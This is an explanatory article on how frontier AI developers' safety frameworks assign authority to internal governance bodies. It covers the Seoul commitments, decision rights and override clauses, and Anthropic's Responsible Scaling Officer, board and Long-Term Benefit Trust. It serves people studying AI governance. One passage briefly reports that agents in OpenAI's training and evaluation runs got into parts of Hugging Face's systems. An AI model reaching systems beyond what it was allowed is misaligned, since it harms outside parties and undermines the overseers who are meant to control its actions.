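# Internal safety governance bodies in frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

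## What the companies promised in Seoul and what a safety framework is

An internal safety governance body is an officer, advisory group, council or board committee that helps an AI developer decide whether one of its most capable models is safe enough to develop further or release. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee on safety and security, and Google DeepMind has several internal councils. The companies describe these bodies in their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks from such models (for instance, help with making a biological weapon) and decides whether to continue developing or releasing them.

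METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI published its own in December. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

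### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea hosted the summit and announced the promise, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on the summit's opening day, 21 May 2024. "Frontier AI" here means general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. The UK government published the official text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a plain-text copy from September 2024 under the same title.

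The text has eight numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs I to V concern the management of risk: signatories will assess their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and keep improving at all of this. Internal governance comes in paragraph VI, which is one sentence long. In it the companies undertake to adhere to the first five paragraphs, among other things by developing and "continuously reviewing" their internal accountability and governance frameworks and by assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". (A governance framework in this sense is the company's internal division of duties. It need not be the same document as the published safety framework.)

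The promise does not mention an officer, committee or board, or require that the people in charge be independent of management or able to stop a release. A company could arguably keep it by giving one manager the job and a budget, since the signatories did not agree on how to measure "sufficient". The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) summarised the promise as a commitment to "accountable governance structures", which sounds firmer than the original text.

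The internal bodies' hardest task comes from Paragraph IV, in which signatories commit to develop and deploy a model only if "they assess" that the remaining risk stays below their thresholds. In the extreme case, they will "not develop or deploy" it. Each company makes this assessment itself, and the Commitments let it choose who inside the company does it. Whoever it chooses may have to decide under pressure from a launch date and against the wishes of the people who built the model.

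In paragraphs VII and VIII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, which cover their governance arrangements as well as their tests. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information whose release would do disproportionate harm, but they should still share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check whether the company follows its own framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

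The Commitments are voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the same press release but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Such measures now exist in the European Union and California.

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, issued ahead of the Paris summit of February 2025, illustrates how a signatory answers the promise on governance. It lists a preparedness team that forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, research teams for safety and alignment, platform teams that enforce usage policies, an advisory group that makes recommendations to leadership, and a board committee with authority to delay a release. The update covers roles and responsibilities, but it gives no headcount, budget or share of computing power for any of these teams,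 so a reader cannot judge whether their resources are sufficient.

The pledge of continuous review is easier to track, at least where a company numbers the versions of its policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them in a series that began with version 3.0 in February 2026. Frequent revision can mean that a company is learning, or that it is loosening terms it no longer wants to meet. Because the text changes, a statement about what a governance body may do applies only to a particular version.

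### Who signed, and who has published a framework

The original sixteen companies included the best-known American developers, along with others from Canada, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the UK government added four more to its list, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025) named the four as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

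The signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. By December 2025, METR counted twelve that had published one. The table combines the list of signatories with the documents in METR's count and in its companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Signatory | Joined | Safety framework as of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May 2024 | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
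| Anthropic | May 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
| G42 | May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Google / Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework |
| IBM | May 2024 | None; a summary of existing governance practices |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | None |
| Meta | May 2024 | Frontier AI Framework |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Frontier Governance Framework |
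| Mistral AI | May 2024 | None |
| Naver | May 2024 | AI Safety Framework |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | Preparedness Framework |
| Samsung Electronics | May 2024 | On-device AI Safety Framework, which METR lists apart |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None |
| xAI | May 2024 | Risk Management Framework |
| Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) | May 2024 | None |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | None |
| Magic | February 2025 | AGI Readiness Policy |
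| MiniMax | February 2025 | None |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment |

More recent information covers only some of these companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of outside experts grade leading developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai were among the nine and still had no framework. Neither did DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which never signed the Seoul commitments. At least twelve of the twenty signatories have therefore published a framework, and the number could be higher because smaller signatories outside the Index may have published one after December 2025.

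The twelve documents also differ in focus. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular domains, such as insecure code or unlawful discrimination, while most of the others concentrate on catastrophic risks.

### How a framework works

Most frameworks use roughly the same steps to get from a feared harm to a decision about a model. OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons is a convenient example because the company has published its wording for most of the steps.

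Staff start by writing a threat model, a plausible account of how someone (or the model itself) could get from a given ability to severe harm. The three that METR finds most often in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. Meta, for example, describes small groups of people with low or moderate skill becoming able to carry out complex laboratory work.

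The company derives a capability threshold from the threat, which is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a special decision. OpenAI uses two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. One way to reach "Critical" is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Capability thresholds are a proxy for risk rather than a measure of it, as the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, notes in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The Forum adds that companies may instead define thresholds by the likelihood or severity of harm.

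The next step is evaluation, which tests whether a model has reached the threshold. A careless test makes a model look safer than it is, so the more careful frameworks commit to elicitation, the effort to draw out everything the model can do. METR found such a commitment in seven of the twelve frameworks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. None of these results shows on its own that the model has crossed a threshold, so someone has to consider them together and judge whether it has.

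If the model is at or near the threshold, the developer must have safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without restrictions. Others limit what users can get from the model through refusals, monitoring, and restricting access to trusted customers.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Under its first framework, OpenAI scored each model's risk before and after safeguards. It could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing those that scored "high" or below. The second version, which METR quotes, allows OpenAI to deploy a model that reaches High once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. People had to assign the scores under the first framework too, but the new wording leaves more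 to the judgment of whoever decides what is sufficient.

The company then decides whether to continue training, use the model inside the company (internal deployment), release it, add safeguards first, or stop. When only a few frameworks existed, the Frontier Model Forum wrote in its brief that all of them included a commitment to take action, such as restricting development and deployment until safeguards are effective. By December 2025, this was no longer true of every framework. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight, and Cohere's framework had neither. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

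### Where a governance body comes in

Engineers and researchers do most of the work along this path. A governance body can become involved at any point, and its decision right (what it may do at that point) can range from hearing about a matter to halting it.

| Step | What staff bring forward | What a governance body might do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A threat model | Approve it, or ask for threats it leaves out |
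| Capability threshold | Wording for the framework | Approve the wording and later changes to it |
| Evaluation | Test results and a conclusion | Challenge the conclusion, or ask for more tests |
| Safeguards | A plan and evidence that it works | Recommend or require something stronger |
| Residual risk | An estimate of what remains | Accept it, or send it back |
| Decision | A proposal to train, use or release | Receive notice of it, advise on it, approve it or halt it |

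The same body can have different powers at different steps. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's threat models, according to wording quoted by METR. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises the group's role in safeguards for a particular model as making recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. A reader who saw only the sentence on threat models would overestimate the group's power over releases.

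A body may also review decisions after others have made them, which is called oversight. Oversight sometimes includes the power to reverse those decisions, but whether it does is not clear from the word alone.

All twelve frameworks in METR's count have some provision on accountability, and fewer have provisions on thresholds or halting conditions. But the standard for accountability provisions is low. The Frontier Model Forum writes in its brief that firms *should* define thresholds and outline their assessments, whereas frameworks *may* list the commitments that ensure internal compliance, "to the extent feasible" and where other documents do not already cover them.

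### The company terms

A governance body's power depends on who has authority over it. The chief executive runs the company day to day and heads its staff. The board of directors appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and has final responsibility for the company. When a developer is part of a larger group, the board that matters is usually the parent company's. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet, whose board also oversees search, advertising and cloud computing.

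A board committee is a group of directors whom the full board has assigned to handle a subject, such as audit, pay or safety. The board delegates powers to the committee and can normally take them back. An advisory group of employees differs from a board committee, even where the names sound similar, because its members work under the chief executive, whose plans they may have to oppose.

An independent director is a board member who does not work for the company and has no business tie to it close enough to sway their judgement. Stock exchanges set detailed tests of independence for listed companies, while private companies have more freedom to choose their own. An independent director may still know little about AI or lack the time and staff to question what management presents.

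A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, which directors must balance against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's main operating company. This status gives directors more legal room to hold back a profitable model, but it doesn't require the company to set up a safety body.

### Authority and evidence

Even before Seoul, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI had observed in the journal *AI & Society* that it is not always clear whether the researchers and engineers, the legal department, or the governance team is responsible for managing risk in an AI company. The frameworks have since introduced many titles, but they are less clear about the powers that come with them. In its 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to end its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory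 Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

It is even harder to establish whether companies keep the commitments in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve of these documents and reports a median score of about 18 per cent. It concludes that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will decide or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. Anyone judging these bodies therefore has to ask how much authority each one has and what an outsider can confirm.

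## How to tell what authority a governance body has

Seven questions are usually enough to work out a governance body's authority from the company's safety framework. The table gives each question with an invented sentence that would answer it. These sentences all give the body a lot of authority, but one that gives it little can be just as clear. For example, "the committee advises the chief executive, who decides" fully answers question 2.

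| | Question | A sentence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which decisions reach the body, and do they include training and internal deployment? | "The committee considers each model before further training, before staff use it and before release." |
| 2 | Does the body only hear about a decision, or does it advise, approve or halt? | "The company may not release a model without the committee's approval." |
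| 3 | Who can override the body, and must someone record the override? | "Only the board may override a refusal, and it must record its reasons." |
| 4 | What happens if members disagree or the text is silent? | "If the vote is a tie, the company holds the model back until the board decides." |
| 5 | Who appoints and removes the members, and do they gain from a launch? | "The board appoints and removes members, whose pay does not depend on releases." |
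| 6 | Who writes the evidence the body reads? | "A team outside the development group runs the tests and reports to the committee." |
| 7 | Who may change the framework? | "Changes take effect once the board has approved them and the company has published a list of them." |

The questions draw on older industries, mainly banking, where some employees have long had the job of restraining the business that pays them.

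### Three lines of defence

Banks divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". The first line is the business, which takes risks and has to manage them. The second consists of the risk management and compliance functions, which monitor the business independently. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the whole arrangement works and reports to the board. The Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors agree common standards, defines the model this way in its guidance *Corporate governance* (2026). The model spread widely after the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

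*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how the three lines model could apply to an AI company. Research leads and product managers form the first line, under an executive such as the chief technology officer. Risk, legal and compliance staff form the second, though a legal team belongs there only if it supports the first line without making decisions itself. So a governance body that only advises on releases resembles an ordinary second line, while one that can veto a release has more power than the standard model gives a second line.

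The Basel Committee says a bank's chief risk officer, who heads the risk function, should report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet directors without executives present. The officer should not run a business that earns revenue or, in principle, hold another senior post such as head of finance. According to the Bank for International Settlements' summary, *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, the board or its risk committee should also approve the officer's appointment and dismissal. These safeguards protect an officer whose formal power can be modest. The Basel Committee's list of the risk function's main tasks includes "influencing and, when necessary, challenging" risky decisions, but not vetoing them. A chief executive may still find it hard to ignore an officer who has direct access to the board and cannot be dismissed without board approval.

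Outside directors also depend on what executives tell them, a weakness that internal audit can address. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) describes how the chief risk officer could tell the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit could tell it how far to trust that report. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether a developer follows its safety framework. From public information, he thought that most frontier developers had neither a chief risk officer nor an internal audit function. He advised large technology companies to extend their existing risk and audit teams to AI, and smaller labs to assign people to both jobs.

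In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) include governance among the things to audit: who has the right to make which decisions, whether releases pass through the required gates, and how overrides work. They rate this kind of audit as cheaper and less disruptive than testing models. Its findings also stay valid for longer, since committees change less often than models.

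### Why each question matters

Harm can occur before a model is released, though a company may treat release as its one big safety decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. A committee that considered only releases would have had no authority over those runs. Gomez and colleagues add that external checks largely miss the risks of internal use before release, so the company's own bodies may be the only ones able to catch them.

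Earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, also shape the release decision. A reader should therefore check how the framework defines "deployment" and who decides that a matter is serious enough to go to the committee.

The main verb then places the body on a ladder of four decision rights.

| Decision right | Typical wording | If the body objects to a launch | If the body does nothing |
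|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | "Management will notify the committee" | The launch can go ahead | The launch can go ahead |
| Advise | "The committee makes a recommendation" | The launch can go ahead | The launch can go ahead, unless the text requires advice first |
| Approve | "Release requires the committee's approval" | The launch stops | The launch stops |
| Halt | "The committee may suspend a release" | The launch stops | The launch can go ahead |

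The power to approve and the power to halt are easy to confuse because either can stop a launch. When a committee's approval is required, management has to ask for it and wait, whereas a committee that can only halt has to notice the problem itself and act in time. But approval is required only at the points the framework lists, while a power to halt may also cover a model already in use, so a body is best equipped when it has both.

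The words "review", "consult" and "oversee" do not show how much authority a body has. Unless another sentence gives the body a specific power, it is safest to read all three as advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues are stricter. They don't count a right to recommend a stop as control, and they regard a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as only a claim.

An override clause can weaken a committee's authority, however strong the verb that grants it. If the chief executive can set aside the committee's refusal without telling anyone, the committee has little more than a right to advise. A duty to record overrides discourages them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the company to record, before it acts, who challenged the decision, what they said, and who overrode any warning. The absence of an override clause is weak evidence that the committee's decisions are final, since the chief executive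 or the board can probably override them unless the framework rules this out.

Frameworks can also leave gaps about voting, ties and deadlines. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Where a framework doesn't specify these things, the ordinary chain of command applies, so the chief executive usually decides. A company can choose the opposite default, in which one objection is enough to stop, as in a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the rocket.

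The next question is what a member risks by saying no. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing an outside supervisor by asking who can fire them and who pays their pension, and the same test works for insiders. Members may also gain from a launch through bonuses, promotion or shares. The Basel Committee says that risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run. AI companies would struggle to meet that standard, because the people who understand a model best are often the ones who built it.

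A committee with a full veto can still approve a dangerous model if it relies on a summary that makes bad test results look good. Schuett points out that the people who develop a model often also run the evaluations during training, and that they may play down worrying results, consciously or not, because they want to ship. A committee is better protected if a separate team does the testing and if members can see the raw results, question staff and order more tests.

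Finally, whoever can amend the framework can reduce the body's powers. An executive who can raise a capability threshold the week before a launch does not need to override the body. In banking, the risk function develops the risk framework and the board approves it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that without a published list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment. It also matters who can grant waivers, since an exception can have the same effect as a change to the rule.

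### An invented committee

Suppose a developer has a Model Safety Committee with seven members. Four are managers who report to the head of product. The other three are a safety researcher, a security engineer and a lawyer, who report elsewhere. The framework reads: "The committee recommends by majority vote whether to release a model. The chief executive may overrule it."

Tests on a new model produce worrying but inconclusive results. The safety researcher, the engineer and the lawyer want to delay the launch by two months. The head of product and the chief executive want to launch on time. Assume for now that the four product managers vote the way their boss wants, and that any of them would vote for the delay if they reported to someone else.

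| Version of the framework | Votes for and against release | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 4–3 | The committee recommends release |
| "Recommends" becomes "must approve" | 4–3 | The committee approves release |
| One product manager now reports to the board's risk committee | 3–4 | The committee recommends against release, and the chief executive may launch anyway |
| Both changes | 3–4 | The launch stops unless the chief executive overrules the committee |
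| Both changes, and only the board may overrule | 3–4 | The launch stops unless the board overrules the committee |

Under the original text, the chief executive never has to overrule the safety committee. The company could truthfully announce that the committee had backed the launch even if every member from outside the product group had voted against it.

Changing the verb so that the committee can refuse a launch doesn't affect this vote, because the product managers have a majority. If one of them voted against the launch, it would lose 3–4, and to go ahead the chief executive would have to overrule a refusal rather than ignore a recommendation. Changing only one reporting line makes the committee object, but its objection doesn't stop the launch. Stopping it takes both changes, and even then the chief executive can restart it unless that power moves to the board.

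Suppose that both changes are in force and one of the four objectors misses the meeting, so the vote is 3–3. Under "must approve", the launch can't go ahead yet because there is no majority for release. If the framework said "may halt" instead, the same tied vote would let the launch go ahead, because there would be no majority for halting.

People sometimes vote against their managers, so the count shows where members face pressure, not how they will vote. The manager with the new reporting line may still hope the head of product will promote them. In every version, staff could have been using the model for months before the committee met, because the text mentions only release.

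### The case against a strong veto

One objection to giving every committee a veto is that reviews could slow releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, so a committee that took 30 days to review each one would use more than a quarter of that interval. Schuett concedes that even internal audit, which has no veto, might have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months, on top of the six months OpenAI had already spent on safety research, risk assessment and refinement.

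Critics of the three lines model, whose arguments Schuett reviews, say that risk staff often lack the skills to challenge the people they monitor. A committee without those skills may block harmless models and let dangerous ones through. The critics also fear that extra layers of control make it less clear who is responsible, because people at each layer can assume that another layer will catch mistakes. A product team may check its own work less carefully if it knows a committee will check it too.

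Defenders of strong oversight reply that it is meant to cause some delay, and that haste is expensive too. Schuett notes that Alphabet lost about 100 billion dollars in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, though this is evidence about the cost of embarrassment rather than catastrophe. A company can also keep the veto narrow so that routine updates don't have to wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give a supervisor inside the company, paid from an independent fund, the power to stop actions on a short published list, such as very large training runs, releases above a stated capability level, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment.

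A company can improve the committee's expertise by hiring better people, but Schuett sees few candidates who know both AI and auditing. Schuett suggests training AI experts in auditing and auditors in AI, which takes time. Until enough people are trained, a committee may have to choose between members who understand the model and members who have no stake in it.

A better way to avoid blurred responsibility is to separate the power to block a launch from responsibility for going ahead with it. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop production without becoming responsible for the car's design. Similarly, a framework can make one executive responsible for each launch and still let a committee block it.

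There is little evidence for or against strong vetoes. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. There is some evidence that internal audit does, including a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But perceived risk is a weak measure, and internal audit is not a veto. The case for strong vetoes therefore rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, and it also depends on people using the power they have. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

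## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic leaves most decisions about severe risks from its Claude models to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) normally learn of these decisions after they are made, but in one situation both must give their approval. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect part of the board.

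Anthropic sets out these rules in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The following answers to the seven questions are based on version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Question | Answer in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Which decisions? | A Risk Report every three to six months on all released models and some internal ones. The RSO also approves "relevant" decisions on development and deployment |
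| Which decision right? | The chief executive and the RSO approve. The board and the LTBT are informed, and approve only in the marginal-risk case |
| Who can override? | No clause on overriding the chief executive and the RSO, or on recording an override |
| What if they disagree? | No rule |
| Who appoints the RSO? | No rule on appointment, dismissal or pay |
| Who writes the evidence? | Anthropic's own experts |
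| Who changes the policy? | The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT |

### The officer's six duties

Anthropic describes the RSO as the member of staff responsible for implementing the policy. The duties include, but are not limited to, these six:

1. proposing updates to the policy when it needs them
2. approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
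3. reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
4. overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets sufficient resources
5. receiving and addressing reports that the company may have broken the policy
6. making judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

The power to approve decisions gives the RSO more formal authority than a bank's chief risk officer usually has. The limits of this power are unclear because the policy does not define which decisions are "relevant". The release of a new flagship model surely qualifies, but a larger training run or wider staff access to a model still in testing might not.

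The last duty on the list may matter as much as the power to approve. Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests and uses many terms that someone has to interpret, such as "significantly more capable" when comparing a new model with earlier ones. Anthropic (2026) recounts in its version history that, in the policy's first year, staff replaced the placeholder tasks in its tests of how well a model could work on its own. On one reading of the policy, the company should have amended the text first. Anthropic thought the new tests were better and the risk minimal, and it may have been right. But its generous reading of an ambiguous sentence let it change the tests without going through the amendment procedure.

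The RSO's duty to oversee resources is similar to the Seoul commitment, but the policy does not specify a budget or staff for the RSO. It is therefore unclear what the RSO could do if a team had too few people.

### How a Risk Report moves through the company

Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of the risks of the company's models and of its decisions about them. A system card, by contrast, accompanies a particular model.

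Anthropic's subject-matter experts first assess the risks and write a draft. For each threat, they describe the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. They also have to say whether the models' benefits justify that risk and, if so, why.

The company then asks staff to criticize the draft, and in particular to point out weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders too. The authors may revise the draft in response.

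The Report and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the RSO, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company should do about developing and deploying its models. After approving the Report, they must promptly send it to the board and the LTBT, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. Anthropic also publishes a redacted version of the Report.

The rule on feedback is a strength because directors and trustees can read objections from Anthropic's staff as well as the executives' conclusions. Employees can also check the final text, since at least 200 of them receive the full Report and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. An employee who knows that a test went badly can therefore see whether the Report includes that result.

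The drafting stage offers less protection because Anthropic does not require the experts who write the assessment to work outside the teams that build the models. Schuett's warning about developers who play down worrying results applies to these experts too.

Risk Reports also follow a regular schedule that isn't tied to model releases. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model, separate from the Risk Report. For a model that only staff use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or of automating research. If the company starts using such a model between two Reports, the next Report must discuss how it made that decision and whether the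 decision still looks reasonable. That discussion comes after the model is already in use, and the main protection beforehand is the RSO's separate duty to approve relevant decisions.

### When rivals' risks become part of the argument

The board and the LTBT gain approval rights when Anthropic relies heavily on what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models pose much of the same danger anyway.

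Suppose three rivals already sell models that can help a small team build a biological weapon, and Anthropic has a fourth with slightly better safeguards. The absolute risk from Anthropic's model is high, since someone could use it to kill many people. The marginal risk may still be low if an attacker could just as easily use one of the other three. Anthropic could then admit that its model is dangerous and still argue for releasing it.

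Anthropic allows this argument because it believes a pause by one careful company could make matters worse. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument's weakness is that every developer can use it. If each of the four companies in the example points to the other three, they can all truthfully call their own contributions small while the total risk stays high.

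It therefore makes sense to require approval from people further from the launch. When marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report, so the trust can block approval even if every director is in favour. This is the most direct say the policy gives the trustees over the company's models.

Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the argument has played a major role. By default, this seems to fall to the RSO, whose duties include interpreting the policy. The RSO would then be judging whether their own decision needs someone else's approval.

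The wording leaves room for a lenient reading of when further approval is needed. If Anthropic thinks that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead "partly" by marginal risk analysis, it must add material to the Report, including a comparison with competitors and an account of its efforts to get governments to act. But it needs approval beyond that of the chief executive and the RSO only if the analysis plays "a major role". A Report could therefore contain several pages about competitors and still go out on the approval of those two people. The board and the trust would see those pages when they received the Report, and the board could insist that the matter needed its approval, but the chief executive and the RSO would already have made their decision.

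Another problem is that the policy, read literally, requires the board and the trust to approve a Risk Report, and Anthropic may want to release a model when no new Report is due. Suppose it publishes a Report in March and wants to release a much stronger model in May, mainly because rivals have released similar ones. It has to publish an analysis of the new model, but the next Report may not be due until September, so the board and the trust would have no new Report to approve in May. Anthropic might well ask for their approval anyway, since the rule is evidently meant to involve them in such a decision.

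The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's promises to delay a model. The company promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it is clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies and will have to use its best judgment. It does not assign that judgment to the board or the trust.

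### If the chief executive and the officer disagree

The policy gives the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the RSO together but has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The most natural reading is that both must agree, so either can withhold approval.

This protects a cautious chief executive well, because an RSO who wants to launch cannot force a launch, but it protects a cautious RSO less. The RSO is a member of staff, and Anthropic does not state in the policy who appoints or dismisses the RSO. If the ordinary chain of command applies, the chief executive could replace the RSO or make it clear that the RSO should give way.

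The board might never learn of such a dispute. The duty to inform the board and the trust begins only once the chief executive and the RSO have approved a Report. If the RSO objected for two weeks and then gave in, the directors would receive the joint decision and the staff's feedback, but the policy doesn't require either to include the RSO's earlier objections. Requiring every disagreement to be reported to the board would close this gap. The policy could also require the board's consent before anyone removed the RSO.

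Refusing to approve a Risk Report would not necessarily stop a model, since many of the models it covers are already in use. To stop a launch, the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to withhold approval of the deployment itself.

### A co-founder as the officer

The first RSO was Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, succeeded him in October 2024. Anthropic does not name the RSO in version 3.4.

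Both men have also been in charge of building the technology. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), Kaplan was chief science officer and oversaw the development of Anthropic's foundational models with other senior technical leaders. McCandlish was chief architect, and had been chief technology officer until October 2025. Kaplan's two jobs are close to the combination the Basel Committee warns banks against, because Anthropic sells the models he helped to develop.

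Kaplan also gains if they sell well. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the company's amended share prospectus, reports that he held about 242.4 million shares on 30 September 2026, McCandlish 243.4 million, and Amodei, the chief executive, 245.3 million. The two people who approve a Risk Report would have almost equal stakes in the company's success if Kaplan still held the post. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their personal wealth to charity. This weakens the personal motive, but a fifth of Kaplan's holding would still be about 48 million shares, and a founder who cares about the charities also has a reason to want the shares to rise.

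However, having a co-founder in the post has advantages. Kaplan understands the models well enough to recognise a poor test, and he can contradict the chief executive with less fear for his career than a hired compliance manager. He is also harder to sideline because he has a vote in the founders' company that controls half of Anthropic's voting power.

Kaplan's standing as a co-founder helps him resist pressure from one executive, but it does little to correct a mistake that the founders share, such as overconfidence that the world is safer if Anthropic remains a leading AI developer. An outside officer would be more likely to question that belief but would need protection from dismissal, which the policy does not provide.

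Staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They must have a choice of recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member.

That rule keeps the officer from being the only judge of a complaint about the officer's own conduct. But it does not require the board member to be independent of management, so Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's board chair, president and co-founder, would satisfy it. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports of possible breaches, substantiated or not, and must be told promptly of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. The LTBT has no right to these updates. Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation, and in March 2026 it published changes to its complaints procedure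 that let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

### How these powers have changed since 2023

Most of Anthropic's revisions of the policy were about capability thresholds and tests, but several changed who decides and what they see.

| Version | Effective date | Change in governance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic commits to appointing an RSO |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The RSO gets more duties. Staff criticism and outside expertise become part of the assessments. The company drops the idea of having the board approve tests in advance |
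| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | None in the changelog |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Risk Reports become the main document for decisions |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic revises how it uses staff feedback on Risk Reports |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The LTBT gets new powers over outside reviews and a right to regular briefings |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | None for the board, trust or RSO. Anthropic refines the rules for analysing models between Reports |
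| 3.4 | July 2026 | At least 200 staff, instead of all staff with regular clearance, receive the unredacted Report |

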